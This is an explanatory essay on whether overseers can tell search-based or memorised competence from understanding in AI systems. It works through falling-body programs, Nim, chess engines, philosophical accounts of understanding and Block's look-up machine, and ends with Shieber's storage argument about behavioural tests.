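# Can oversight tell search-based competence apart from understanding in AI systems?

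## What search, compression and understanding are, and what an overseer can observe

An artificial intelligence (AI) system may reach a right answer by using something like a working account of its subject, by trying a great many options and keeping whatever passes a test, or by reproducing, exactly or in shortened form, answers from its training data. An overseer is a person or institution that has to decide how far to trust the system's outputs, such as a hospital choosing diagnostic software or a journal editor assessing a machine-written proof. Overseers usually see the answers but little of how the system reached them. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether an overseer can tell these methods apart, and about whether the method affects which answers deserve trust.

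*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) presents the problem with two imaginary programs. Both take a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP holds a table of distances measured for different times and returns the matching entry. EQUATION holds no measurements and computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION can get answers wrong because its formula leaves out air resistance, which affected every measurement in the table.

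Chen and colleagues have two fictional scientists disagree about which program understands falling bodies better. Dr Benchmark judges by the score and picks LOOK-UP. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because its formula captures how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP's table only lists cases.

For a fall of 2.5 seconds, a time missing from the table, EQUATION returns ½ × 9.8 × 2.5², or 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no answer. A programmer could patch LOOK-UP with a rule for filling gaps, such as taking the midpoint of the two nearest entries. The distances for 2 and 3 seconds are 19.6 and 44.1 metres (ignoring air), so the rule would give 31.9 metres, a little over a metre too far. But the patched program would no longer be a pure look-up table, because the rule is a small piece of general information about falling, and it wouldn't help beyond the last entry. The programs differ even more when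 the setting changes. To predict falls on the Moon, EQUATION needs one new number, the Moon's weaker gravity, while LOOK-UP needs a new table of measurements made there.

EQUATION will be badly wrong about a feather because it leaves out the air. But its errors follow a pattern. The predicted distance is always too long, and a physicist can say in advance which objects will show the largest errors. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) counts patterned error among the signs of understanding and erratic error as a sign of its absence.

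### Search

Search means generating many candidate moves, programs or answers and keeping those that score best or pass a check. The game of Nim shows it at a size one can work by hand. Counters lie in heaps. Two players take turns, each removing as many counters as they like from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Start with a heap of two and a heap of one, written (2, 1). The first player has three moves:

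- Take both counters from the larger heap, leaving (0, 1). The opponent takes the last counter and wins.
- Take the single counter, leaving (2, 0). The opponent takes both remaining counters and wins.
- Take one counter from the larger heap, leaving (1, 1). The opponent has to take one of the two, and the first player takes the other and wins.

These moves and replies form a game tree. A search program works through it in the same way, listing the moves, then the replies to each move, until every line of play has ended. It marks each ending as a win or a loss and carries the marks back towards the start. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position. Here, only the third move wins. Only the rules are specific to Nim, so the same program would solve noughts and crosses if given that game's rules.

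A person can instead find the winning move with a rule. With two heaps, a player who leaves them equal will win, because that player can then copy each of the opponent's moves on the other heap. The rule gives (1, 1) at once. It also works for heaps of 1,000 and 999 (take one counter from the larger heap), where a search may have about a million distinct positions to label. On the small board both methods produce the same move, so someone who sees only the move cannot tell which one produced it.

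Chess has far too many possible lines of play for a program to search them all to the end. A chess program therefore looks some way ahead, stops, and applies an evaluation function, which estimates how good a position is. In programs modelled on AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, a neural network makes this estimate and also guides which moves the program tries first. A good move from such a program depends on both the network and the search, and an overseer cannot tell from the move alone how much each contributed.

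Search is also common outside games. For example, a language model can write a thousand candidate programs while a second program runs each one and keeps any that pass the tests. The second program is a checker, a procedure that accepts or rejects a finished answer.

### Compression and understanding

Compression replaces data with a shorter description from which one can reproduce or predict the data. In Queloz and Beckmann's example, the string ABABAB shrinks to "Repeat AB". This works because anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict the next letter and need not store it. A random string has no pattern, so it cannot be compressed.

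EQUATION compresses the facts about falling. One line of algebra, with some corrections for the air, stands in for a table of any length. LOOK-UP compresses nothing, since each further time costs a further entry. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats such memorisation as the limiting case, in which the size of what a system stores grows with the number of examples and not with the complexity of the regularities behind them. (Theorists measure the saving by description length, the number of bits needed to write down the rule together with whatever the rule fails to predict.)

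Two compressions of the same data can be useful for very different things. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws of motion. Queloz and Beckmann compare him with a stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand. The shorthand shortens the catalogue by exploiting regularities in the notation. Only Kepler's laws, which exploit regularities in the orbits, help anyone predict where Venus will be next month.

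Understanding is the most disputed of these terms, but most philosophers start from the idea that to understand something is "to see how things hang together", a phrase Chen and colleagues take from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Someone who understands a subject grasps how its parts depend on one another, and so can say what would change if something were different. Queloz and Beckmann contrast a novice driver, who knows to pull over when the temperature gauge reaches the red, with a mechanic, who knows that the radiator cools the fluid, that the fluid circulates and keeps the engine from overheating, and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow. Both will stop the car, but only the mechanic can work out which repair will help.

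Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and one system can combine it with the other routes. Freeborn expects a single network to memorise some material and have a real grasp of some regularities. An overseer therefore does better to ask whether a particular system understands a particular subject than whether AI understands in general. The accounts disagree about what the grasp of connections consists of and whether a machine can have it.

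### Why past scores may not carry over

Developers usually test a system on cases of the same kind as those in its training data, mixed in roughly the same proportions. In statistical terms, both sets come from the same distribution. Distribution shift is a change in that mix between testing and use, and a case unlike anything in training or testing is out of distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the examples of a medical model moved to another hospital and a vision system given a new camera in a new climate. It concludes that a low error rate in the old setting does not by itself imply a low one in the new, because the inference needs some known relation between the two settings.

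The relation can fail in different ways. Let X be the inputs and Y the correct answers. Sometimes P(X), the probability of meeting each input, changes while P(Y | X), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. This happens when a test uses whole seconds and later questions use half-seconds. In other cases P(Y | X) itself changes, as it does when the falling object is on the Moon. EQUATION gives correct answers for half-seconds without modification, and for the Moon once someone corrects g. It fails on a long fall through thick air because the assumption behind the formula no longer holds. For any system, past scores are a reliable guide to new cases only if whatever produced those scores still works there.

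*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites 2018 research on pneumonia detection in which performance varied between hospitals and models could exploit hospital-specific information. If one hospital sees many more pneumonia patients than another, a model can raise its score by identifying which hospital an image came from. That clue is useless at a third hospital, and an overseer could not have foreseen the problem from the earlier score.

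Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, call a player who wins from the standard opening a champion, and one who finds the best move in any legal position an expert. They illustrate the difference with a Nim board that has one heap of two counters and, say, a hundred heaps of one. The first player wins by taking the whole heap of two. This leaves an even number of single counters, which the players remove one at a time until the opponent has no move. A program that has memorised this opening will win every game it starts. But suppose it has to play from the middle of a game, with the heap of two untouched and 57 single counters left. The winning move is then to take one counter from the heap of two, whereas with 58 single counters left it is to take both. The right move depends on whether the number of single counters is odd or even, and games from the usual start don't test whether the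 program knows this.

One response is to limit the claim to what the test covered. Engineers of automated cars do this when they specify the roads, weather and traffic for which they have evaluated a vehicle. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) extends the practice to AI systems generally, treating the users and conditions of the test as part of the claim and requiring more evidence for a wider one. This is sound, but overseers often have to act before that evidence exists. Queloz and Beckmann think the ordinary concept of understanding developed to meet this need among people. Two students can earn the same marks, one by rote and one by grasping the principle, and a teacher who finds out which is which can predict how each will do on a new problem. That inference rests on long experience of human students, so it may not work for machines.

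### What an overseer can observe

An overseer has four kinds of evidence: the system's answers to questions the overseer chooses, the number of attempts behind an answer, the system's internal workings, and its training history.

The choice of questions matters more than their number. A single query about 2.5 seconds separates LOOK-UP from EQUATION, while the full test ranked them in the wrong order for performance on new cases. A behavioural test is any test that uses only a system's responses to inputs. Queloz and Beckmann suggest including unfamiliar hard cases, what-if questions, and requests to explain the principle at work. Once developers tune a system to a known test, as Chen and colleagues point out, the score becomes poor evidence of anything beyond that test.

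By counting attempts, an overseer can detect search that isn't visible in the final answer. Zhou and Riis examined a chess position in which White can force checkmate in two moves by first sacrificing the queen, a pattern that competent players recognise on sight. The neural network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, initially gave a knight move a probability of 61% and the queen sacrifice 16%. After the search had visited 11 positions, the program ranked the sacrifice first, and after 15 it had found the mate. An overseer who saw only the move would credit the network with what the search had found. In another position, the program missed a forced mate in five even after examining more than a million positions. A low count is ambiguous, however, because LOOK-UP also answers at the first attempt every time.

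An overseer can tell the two falling-body programs apart by opening their files, because one contains a list and the other a formula. A neural network is harder to read because it consists of a great many unlabeled numbers. Researchers have methods for inferring what those numbers represent, but Chen and colleagues warn that the methods apply under limited conditions and can be unreliable. A network may also contain an accurate representation that has no effect on its output, just as a student may remember Newton's law but keep misapplying it.

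An overseer can use a system's training history to identify which questions are new to it. The query about 2.5 seconds exposes LOOK-UP only because the table lacks that entry. An overseer who did not know what the table contained might have asked about 3 seconds instead and been impressed by the answer. Identifying new questions is difficult in practice with language models, because their training data are vast and often private.

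### Evidence of understanding and understanding itself

Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode agree on every fact about the two programs but disagree about what a test score is. Dr Benchmark thinks doing well on the test is at least part of understanding, while Dr Decode thinks it is a symptom that may be present without understanding. Exam results are ambiguous in the same way. A high mark in the bar exam normally counts as evidence that a law graduate understands the law, and this inference relies on what is generally true of people who pass. OpenAI's older model GPT-4 scored within the top 10%, and Chen and colleagues ask whether the mark means the same for a system that has no legal experience and perhaps lacks the ability to generalise that the exam detects in humans.

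To clarify such disputes, they treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and ask people to name both. "Leela Chess Zero" might mean the network alone or the network with its search, and the two perform differently on the queen sacrifice. They then distinguish two core accounts of understanding, an ability-based one in which it consists in patterns of performance and a model-based one in which it consists in internal representations or procedures. Some philosophers combine the two. Either account can add a requirement about the system's subjective experience, or about its history, namely that its contact with the target was of the right kind.

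The query about 2.5 seconds does not settle which core account is right, because a supporter of either can now favour EQUATION. On one account, answering new questions is among the abilities that make up understanding. On the other, the table's failure to answer shows that it lacks the necessary internal structure. The accounts lead to different verdicts only if somebody extends the table to cover every question anyone could ask, which is roughly the machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined for conversation.

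Some philosophers hold that understanding also requires consciousness. An overseer can leave that dispute aside, because there is no accepted way to measure consciousness in a machine, and whether a system is conscious would not explain why LOOK-UP fails at 2.5 seconds and EQUATION succeeds. An overseer needs to predict differences of that sort.

Researcher Keyon Vafa says in Harvard's *Does AI understand?* that there is "definitely no consensus" on what it would mean for an AI system to understand something. Four views matter most to an overseer. The first is that understanding is a set of abilities, so a system understands if it predicts, explains and copes with altered cases well enough. The second is that understanding depends on inner workings, so a system that understands and one that does not may give the same answers. The third is that understanding is compression, which means that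 to understand data is to have a short description that reproduces or predicts it. The fourth is that an overseer who can check the results does not need to know whether the system understands anything.

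## The view that understanding is a set of abilities

Some philosophers think that to understand something is to be able to do certain things with it, such as explain it, predict it and work out how it would change. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands fractions sets some problems and perhaps asks the pupil to explain an answer. If the pupil copes with enough problems of enough kinds, the teacher stops there. These philosophers think the teacher is right to stop, because understanding is nothing more than such abilities.

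### Why abilities might be enough

Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, defend the view that scientific understanding is a set of abilities. People usually find out whether others understand something by setting exams and exercises, rather than by examining their brains. Critics who say a language model can't understand because it only guesses the next word are insisting that understanding requires a particular mechanism, but Barman and colleagues see no reason why a different one could not support it.

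People can feel that they understand something without having the abilities that understanding requires. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overrate how well they understand everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and lower their ratings after trying to write out how the devices work.

A rival tradition treats understanding as a kind of knowledge. The philosopher Henk de Regt, who worked with Barman on the benchmark, objects to this view on three grounds. Knowledge has to be true, but scientists gain understanding from models they know to be false, such as the formula for falling bodies that ignores air resistance. Standards for understanding also vary between periods and disciplines in a way that standards for knowledge do not seem to. And a person can know many facts about a phenomenon without understanding why it happens.

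The objection about false models is open to dispute. Chen and colleagues report the reply that when a simplified model helps, it helps because of its accurate parts. The point about facts is harder to answer, because a person who only knows the facts seems to lack the skill to use them.

### Hills's six abilities

Alison Hills gives the best-known list of such skills in *Understanding Why* (2016), which is about understanding why something is so. Let p be a fact and q the reason for it. On her account, someone who understands why p believes p, believes that q is the reason, and can do six things in suitable circumstances. For Hills, grasping the link between p and q means having it under one's control.

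The game of Nim provides an example. Let p be the fact that a player who leaves two heaps of five can win, and let q be the reason, which is that this player can copy the opponent's moves. Someone who understands why p can:

1. Follow another person's explanation of p. After hearing about copying, the player knows to answer the removal of three counters from the left heap by removing three from the right.
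2. Explain p in their own words, perhaps by saying that whenever the opponent has a move, the same move is available on the other heap, so the opponent runs out first.
3. Infer p from q. Told only that one player can always copy, the player works out that the copier will take the last counter.
4. Infer a similar fact from a similar reason. If a player leaves heaps of 1, 2 and 3, the opponent has six possible moves, and after each of them the player can leave two equal heaps. It follows that leaving 1, 2 and 3 wins as well.
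5. Supply q when told p. Asked why leaving two heaps of five wins, the player mentions copying.
6. Supply a similar reason for a similar fact. Asked why leaving heaps of 5, 5, 7 and 7 wins, the player explains that one can copy within each pair.

A pupil who had learned the lesson by rote could say "copying" on cue and might manage a paraphrase, but would probably be lost with heaps of 1, 2 and 3, where copying alone is not enough to choose a move. Of the abilities in the list, handling new cases therefore does the most to distinguish understanding from rote learning.

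The list is demanding: the Nim search program finds the winning move in any position it has time to search, but neither it nor EQUATION, the falling-body program, can follow or give an explanation. An ability theorist can deny that these programs understand why anything happens, or credit them with a lesser understanding that requires fewer abilities. A language model can at least attempt everything on the list, but Hills requires belief, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs. Someone applying the list to machines would have to drop that requirement or reduce belief to further abilities.

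*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, a reply to Hills, instead defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong. It argues that Hills's list of abilities, which covers giving explanations, following them and drawing conclusions, leaves out the importance of first-personal experience. Another worry is that the list requires people to be articulate. A mechanic who always finds the fault but explains it badly would fail part of the list, yet many people would still say that the mechanic understands engines.

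### Woodward's questions and de Regt's criterion

The philosopher James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), ties explanation to what he calls "what if things had been different" questions. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, so someone with a long record of readings and weather could forecast well. But if someone holds the needle still, the storm will come anyway, because low air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. The forecaster could not learn this from the record alone. An explanation in Woodward's sense lets a person say which changes would make a difference and which would not. Chen and colleagues read him as giving a plain meaning to the metaphor of "seeing" how things hang together, which is being able to answer these questions.

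One could ask what would happen in Nim if taking the last counter meant losing. Copying to the end would then be a mistake, because once the copier leaves one counter in each heap, the opponent takes one and the copier has to take the last one. A player who understands why copying wins under the usual rule can work this out without having played the new version.

The philosopher Carl Hempel regarded understanding as a psychological by-product of research, too subjective to matter to the philosophy of science. De Regt, who starts from the practice of science, answers that scientists need a particular skill to explain anything, and that others can test for this skill. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) restates his criterion that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible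 theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself.

A theory is intelligible to a group of scientists if it has qualities that make it usable for them. This depends partly on their training, so a theory can be intelligible to one group and not to another. De Regt's test is whether the scientists can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. A physicist can see from d = ½gt² that doubling the time quadruples the distance, and that everything falls more slowly where gravity is weaker. Passing the test is enough to show that a theory is intelligible, but de Regt does not require it, because other disciplines may need other tests.

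An example from astrophysics shows why de Regt wants more than a correct output. Some stars that stray too close to a massive black hole break apart and emit visible and ultraviolet light. In 2024, researchers simulated such a star and predicted a surrounding bubble of gas whose surface was at the right temperature to emit that light. The simulation reproduces the signal whether or not anyone can follow the calculations. On de Regt and colleagues' account, astrophysicists understand the signal when they can trace it back through the simulation to the assumptions that produced it.

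### Tests in the same spirit

Alan Turing's test of 1950 is the oldest of the proposals. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing proposed the test to replace the question of whether machines can think, but he also compared it to an oral exam, which shows whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner suggesting that "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet, and the machine replying that it wouldn't scan. One drawback is that the test rewards resemblance to a person, so a machine could fail by knowing more physics than a person would.

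Barman and colleagues propose a Scientific Understanding Benchmark with three kinds of question. For a weight bobbing on a spring, a what-question might ask how stiff the spring is, and a why-question might ask why a heavier weight bobs more slowly. The third kind, which comes from Woodward, asks what would happen if something changed. Some of these questions ask about a change to a quantity in the model, such as making the spring four times as stiff. The time for one bob is 2π√(m/k), where m is the mass and k the stiffness, so it would halve. Others ask about a change outside the model, such as the spring breaking. Experts in each field would write the questions and keep the answers off the internet. The benchmark would give a score on a scale, with no single point at which understanding begins.

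They say that understanding does not consist in internal representations, yet their criterion includes having "a sufficiently complete representation" of the phenomenon. They measure this with what-questions and let a system look up the answers in a database or online. The benchmark remained a proposal. Middlebrooks reported in *Does AI understand what it produces?* that de Regt was still exploring a common measure for people and machines in November 2025.

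Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, add the ability to teach as a test of understanding. A human or machine teacher explains a theory to a student, and a referee then questions the two separately. If the referee finds no difference in quality between their explanations, the teacher counts as understanding the theory. Barman and colleagues object that a good teacher would fail if the student were poor, and that a teacher and student who were equally wrong would pass. Barman and colleagues would instead test the student before and after the lesson and examine the teacher separately.

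Other proposals began as advice to people about their own beliefs. In *Truly Part Of You*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) recommends asking whether one could regenerate a piece of knowledge after losing it. A program that can add will produce "seven plus six is thirteen" again after someone deletes it, but a program that only stored the sentence can't. The test becomes stricter as more knowledge is deleted. Yudkowsky expects that he could prove Pythagoras's theorem again after losing every proof of it. He is less sure that he would notice the theorem if he had lost that too, and he leaves open whether he could reinvent the idea of proof.

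To apply this test to a machine, an overseer would have to remove the knowledge, for instance by training a model on data that omits the theorem, and it is hard to be sure that nothing remains. A parent who commented on *Truly Part Of You* had rederived the quadratic formula for a daughter and could not tell how much faint memories had helped. The test also works only for knowledge that can be derived by reasoning, which excludes facts such as the Spanish word for "desk".

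The writer known as Valentine proposed three related tests in *Gears in understanding* (2017). They measure how tightly the parts of a model constrain one another. In a row of five interlocked gears, neighbours turn in opposite directions, so if the first turns clockwise the fifth does too, even behind a cover. The tests are as follows:

- How much else could one infer if the model turned out to be wrong? If the fifth gear turns anticlockwise, there may be an extra gear behind the cover, or one may be slipping.
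- How incoherent is it to imagine that the model is accurate but one of its variables has a different value?
- Could one work out the value of a variable after forgetting it?

With EQUATION's formula, someone who forgets g but knows that an object falls 19.6 metres in 2 seconds can calculate g as 2d/t², or 9.8 m/s². If an entry is lost from LOOK-UP's table, it can't be recovered from the other entries.

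Zappa (2026), in *Semantic Knowledge Technologies*, defines understanding by five tests for machines that hold scientific knowledge. A machine understands a statement to the degree that it can check the statement against what it already holds, connect its terms to known things, derive consequences by a traceable argument, act on it by running the relevant computations, and report what its knowledge covers and refuse questions outside it. For example, if two databases list different sugars at the same position on a protein, the entries contradict each other only if the observations come from comparable conditions, such as the same organism and tissue. A machine can't check one entry against the other unless the records state those conditions. Zappa does not claim that a machine that passes all five tests is intelligent in any wider sense, and much of the system he describes does not yet exist.

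The proposals differ in which shortcuts they catch. The verdicts below follow from what each test demands; they are not experimental results.

| Test | What the system has to do | Could a look-up table pass? | Could a searching system pass? | Could a compressor pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | Converse so that a judge can't tell it from a person | Only with a stored reply for every possible conversation | Yes, if it can judge which candidate reply sounds human | Yes, if it predicts human conversation well enough |
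| Benchmark of Barman and colleagues | Answer what, why and what-if questions | On stored questions only | Yes, if it can check its candidate answers, for instance in a simulation | Yes, if its short description captures what depends on what |
| Regeneration (Yudkowsky) | Recover knowledge after someone deletes it | No | Yes, if the rules and a way of checking survive | It can recover cases from a rule, but perhaps not the rule itself |
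| Gears (*Gears in understanding*) | Show that each part of a model constrains the others | No, because the entries are independent | Yes, where it can search for values that fit the rest | Yes for a formula like EQUATION's, no for mere shorthand |
| Five tests (Zappa) | Check, connect, derive, act and delimit | It can delimit by listing its entries, but can't derive | Yes, if it records its derivations and its limits | It may derive well but fail to delimit |

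Of the two falling-body programs, LOOK-UP is better at delimiting, although EQUATION usually ranks higher. LOOK-UP can report exactly which times it covers, while EQUATION will return a distance for a feather without warning that the formula does not fit.

Regeneration poses a different problem for compression, because regrowing lost knowledge requires overlap between the pieces, and thorough compression removes overlap. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay, who memorized as little as possible, remarked that knowledge stored so compactly soon becomes unrecoverable if pieces go missing. Another reader doubted that the two conflict so sharply, because deep knowledge lies in the connections between ideas, and removing much of the overlap would destroy those connections.

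### Understanding by search

None of these tests rules out search. A system could draft a thousand answers to a what-if question, check each against a simulation and return the one that matches it best. If it did this reliably across a wide range of questions, it would have the ability the questions test for. An ability theorist would then have to credit it with understanding, just as they would credit a physicist who sees the answer at once.

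De Regt's phrase "without performing exact calculations" need not exclude such a system, because his test describes one way of showing that a theory is intelligible and allows for others. Barman and colleagues adapted the test for machines by replacing the recognition of qualitative consequences with the ability to answer what-if questions, and their version has no restriction on calculation. An ability theorist who wanted to keep that restriction would have to explain why the amount of calculation matters when the answers are equally good.

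The conclusion is easier to accept once it is clear which system has the ability. The Nim program can't do anything on Hills's list, however well it plays. To give it those abilities, a designer would have to add a part that writes explanations and another that rejects bad ones. Chen and colleagues use the term "embedded system" for a trained model together with resources it can call on while running, such as external tools. If the model succeeds only because a simulator filters its answers, the understanding belongs to the model and the simulator together. An overseer who knows this will not expect the understanding to remain after the simulator is disconnected.

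Search also needs some way to recognise a good candidate. The rules of Nim determine who has won, but no comparable procedure determines whether an explanation is good. A searching system with all the abilities Hills lists would need a component that is very good at judging explanations. An opponent could say that the understanding lies in this component and that the search only supplies it with candidates. An ability theorist can accept this, since the component is part of the system. But the need for such a component weakens the suggestion that blind trial and error could produce every ability on the list.

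A smaller question is how to account for speed. A system that needs a week to work out what would happen to a patient on a different drug could help a researcher but not an emergency ward. An ability theorist can handle this by specifying the time allowed as part of the ability.

### From performance to ability

Any test checks a finite number of answers, whereas an ability also covers untested cases. Suppose a program computes the distance an object falls as d = ½gt² + 5(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3). At 1, 2 and 3 seconds the extra term is zero, so the program agrees with the correct formula, d = ½gt². At 4 seconds the extra term adds 30 metres, and the program returns 108.4 metres instead of 78.4. A perfect score on the first three questions therefore can't distinguish this program from one that uses the correct formula. For any longer list of questions, one can construct a similar formula that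 gives the right answer to every question on the list and a wrong answer to the next.

Even without such contrived formulas, it is unclear how broad an ability a system's success demonstrates. Chen and colleagues ask whether EQUATION's success in a vacuum shows an understanding of falling objects in general, or only of medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Real benchmarks raise similar doubts. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, studied whether language models can tell which expressions refer to the same thing, as "Robert" and "he" may in a sentence. The models did well on standard benchmarks but often failed after slight changes that one would expect a person to handle, so their high scores had suggested a broader ability than they had. The models included Meta's Llama 3.1, which is now more than two years old, so the result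 is little evidence about current systems.

The same gap exists with people. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined someone who uses "plus" for an operation that matches addition for small numbers but gives 5 for larger ones. Any finite record of past sums is consistent with some rule of this kind. Teachers still conclude that children can add, and are usually right, because they vary the questions so that a child who was guessing, reciting from memory or following one of the more likely wrong rules would make mistakes. Asking the program with the extra term about 4 seconds exposes its error in the same way.

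If a system correctly answers 300 questions drawn at random from a large pool, its error rate over that pool is probably below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of answering them all correctly (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). This gives no assurance about questions outside the pool, so an examiner needs further reasons to trust the system on those.

Examiners have many such reasons with people. A student can't memorise a million worked solutions, so one who solves a few dozen varied problems probably hasn't learned the answers by rote. A model may have been trained on far more solutions than that, so solving the same problems would be much weaker evidence of its ability. The reply therefore shows that inferring an ability from samples is legitimate for machines, but not that an exam designed for people provides enough evidence. An examiner of machines needs questions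 written after training ended, and variations chosen to test for a machine's likely shortcuts.

Chen and colleagues give the gap between performance and ability as one reason to look inside a system. An ability theorist can welcome this, because looking inside can reveal facts about what the system can do. For example, anyone who reads the code of the program with the extra term can predict its error at 4 seconds without running it.

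## The view that understanding depends on inner workings

Ability theorists look inside a system to find out what it can do. Their opponents think its inner workings are part of understanding, so two systems could give the same answer to every question while only one of them understood. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) illustrates the two positions with a cold and with fluency in Italian. For the opponents, behavior is like a cough, which a child can fake because it is only a symptom of an infection. For ability theorists, it is like an hour of perfect Italian, which nobody can fake because speaking that way is fluency. Much of this debate concerns intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, but Chen and colleagues apply its main example to understanding.

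### Block's machine

That example comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which begins by strengthening the position it opposes. Turing's test relies on a human judge, and judges are easy to fool. When Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Block therefore drops the judge and supposes that someone has defined what counts as a sensible reply. He also requires only the capacity to reply sensibly, since an intelligent person may be paralysed or pretending not to understand. On the strengthened position, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

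He then describes a machine that has this capacity:

1. People can type only so many characters in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous.
2. A very large team picks out every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The machine stores these conversations. When someone types a sentence, it finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the second sentence from it. After the next remark it finds the conversations that match all three sentences so far, and types the fourth sentence from one of those. It continues in this way for an hour.

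A tidier version stores a branching tree with one reply to each possible remark. If a person could make only three different remarks at each of four turns, the tree would need 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 replies.

The machine has a sensible reply to anything a person could type, so it meets the improved definition. But it only matches strings, and Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them. If Block is right, intelligence can't be the capacity to reply sensibly.

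Block argues that the ordinary concept of intelligence already takes account of how a performance comes about, so he is not giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. His example is Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, as White against one and Black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Jones seems brilliant until people learn his method. They then think less of him, although his moves are the same. An ability theorist could reply that further testing would expose Jones, because he would soon lose to a single opponent. But no further question would expose the machine, as long as the conversation stays within the hour.

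Another objection is that the machine cannot reply after the time limit, in the sixty-first minute, whereas a person can carry on. Block points out that people have limits too, and that no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, also locates the fault in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

Block allows that a thinker may work differently from people. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds process information differently from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. But he claims that at least one kind of process, retrieving a stored reply, is not enough for intelligence, however good the replies are.

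### What the argument proves

If Block's argument is sound, no pattern of behaviour is the same thing as intelligence. The argument does not require that anyone could build the machine. His opponents are defining intelligence, and their definition fails if something without intelligence could conceivably fit it.

Behaviour can still be good evidence of understanding. A monkey hitting keys at random could conceivably type an hour of excellent conversation, but nobody doubts their friends' intelligence because of that. To weaken the evidence, one would have to show that systems like the machine are reasonably likely to be among those that pass a behavioural test.

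The argument also gives an overseer little idea of what to look for inside a system, because Block offers one clear example of the wrong workings but no general description of the right ones. He says that his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, suggests that this richness may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and admits that he wishes he could say more.

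### Why no such table could exist

Suppose that the person questioning the machine has ten plausible choices for each word. Two words then give 100 possible histories, and a hundred words give 10¹⁰⁰. The machine needs a stored reply for each history. Its own words don't add to the count, because the table holds only one reply to each. A common estimate puts the number of atoms in the observable universe at roughly 10⁸⁰, so even if every atom could store one reply, the table would need the atoms of 10²⁰ universes. Block's rough figure for an hour's conversation is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, based on a hundred sentences with 10¹⁵ choices for each.

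An atom might hold more than one reply, so Shieber uses a far more generous limit of one bit for every cube with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale below which quantum theory allows no storage. He fills the accessible universe with such cubes and rounds the total up to 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so the length it can cover grows only with the logarithm of its size. The base-2 logarithm of 10²⁰⁰ is a little under 670. English carries about five bits of information per word, so the largest possible table could cover only around 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Doubling the storage would add a fifth of a word. Even if the estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit would be about 800 words.

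A memory that size would also be slow, since no signal travels faster than light. In a later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) requires that a signal have time to reach the edge of the memory and return before the test ends. This cuts the longest test the machine could pass from 36.6 seconds to 26.9. A ball of memory a mile in radius, storing a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, would be enough for a test of 5.6 seconds.

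Block suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes could fit inside a human head. Shieber answers that, under the laws of physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter divides. He grants that the machine is conceivable and that Block has therefore refuted the definition. But no such machine could take an actual test, so a system that passes a long, open-ended one must be using a process that needs far less storage than a list of all possible conversations.

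This conclusion depends on how the judge chooses the questions. A table that held only the conversations the judge was going to have would be small. Shieber assumes that judges draw their conversations at random from all possible ones. If a machine can handle fewer than half of these, the chance that it will reply sensibly in more than three-quarters of k random tests is at most e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

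Most benchmarks don't meet this assumption. A program could answer a fixed exam of 1,000 questions from a table with 1,000 entries, which would fit on any phone. Shieber similarly warns about the "cooked demo", where a friendly questioner keeps to topics the program handles well. Everyone who reads the transcript sees an apparent pass, and only the questioner knows how weak the evidence is. The counting argument therefore supports an overseer who chose the questions and kept them secret far more than one who reads a published score.

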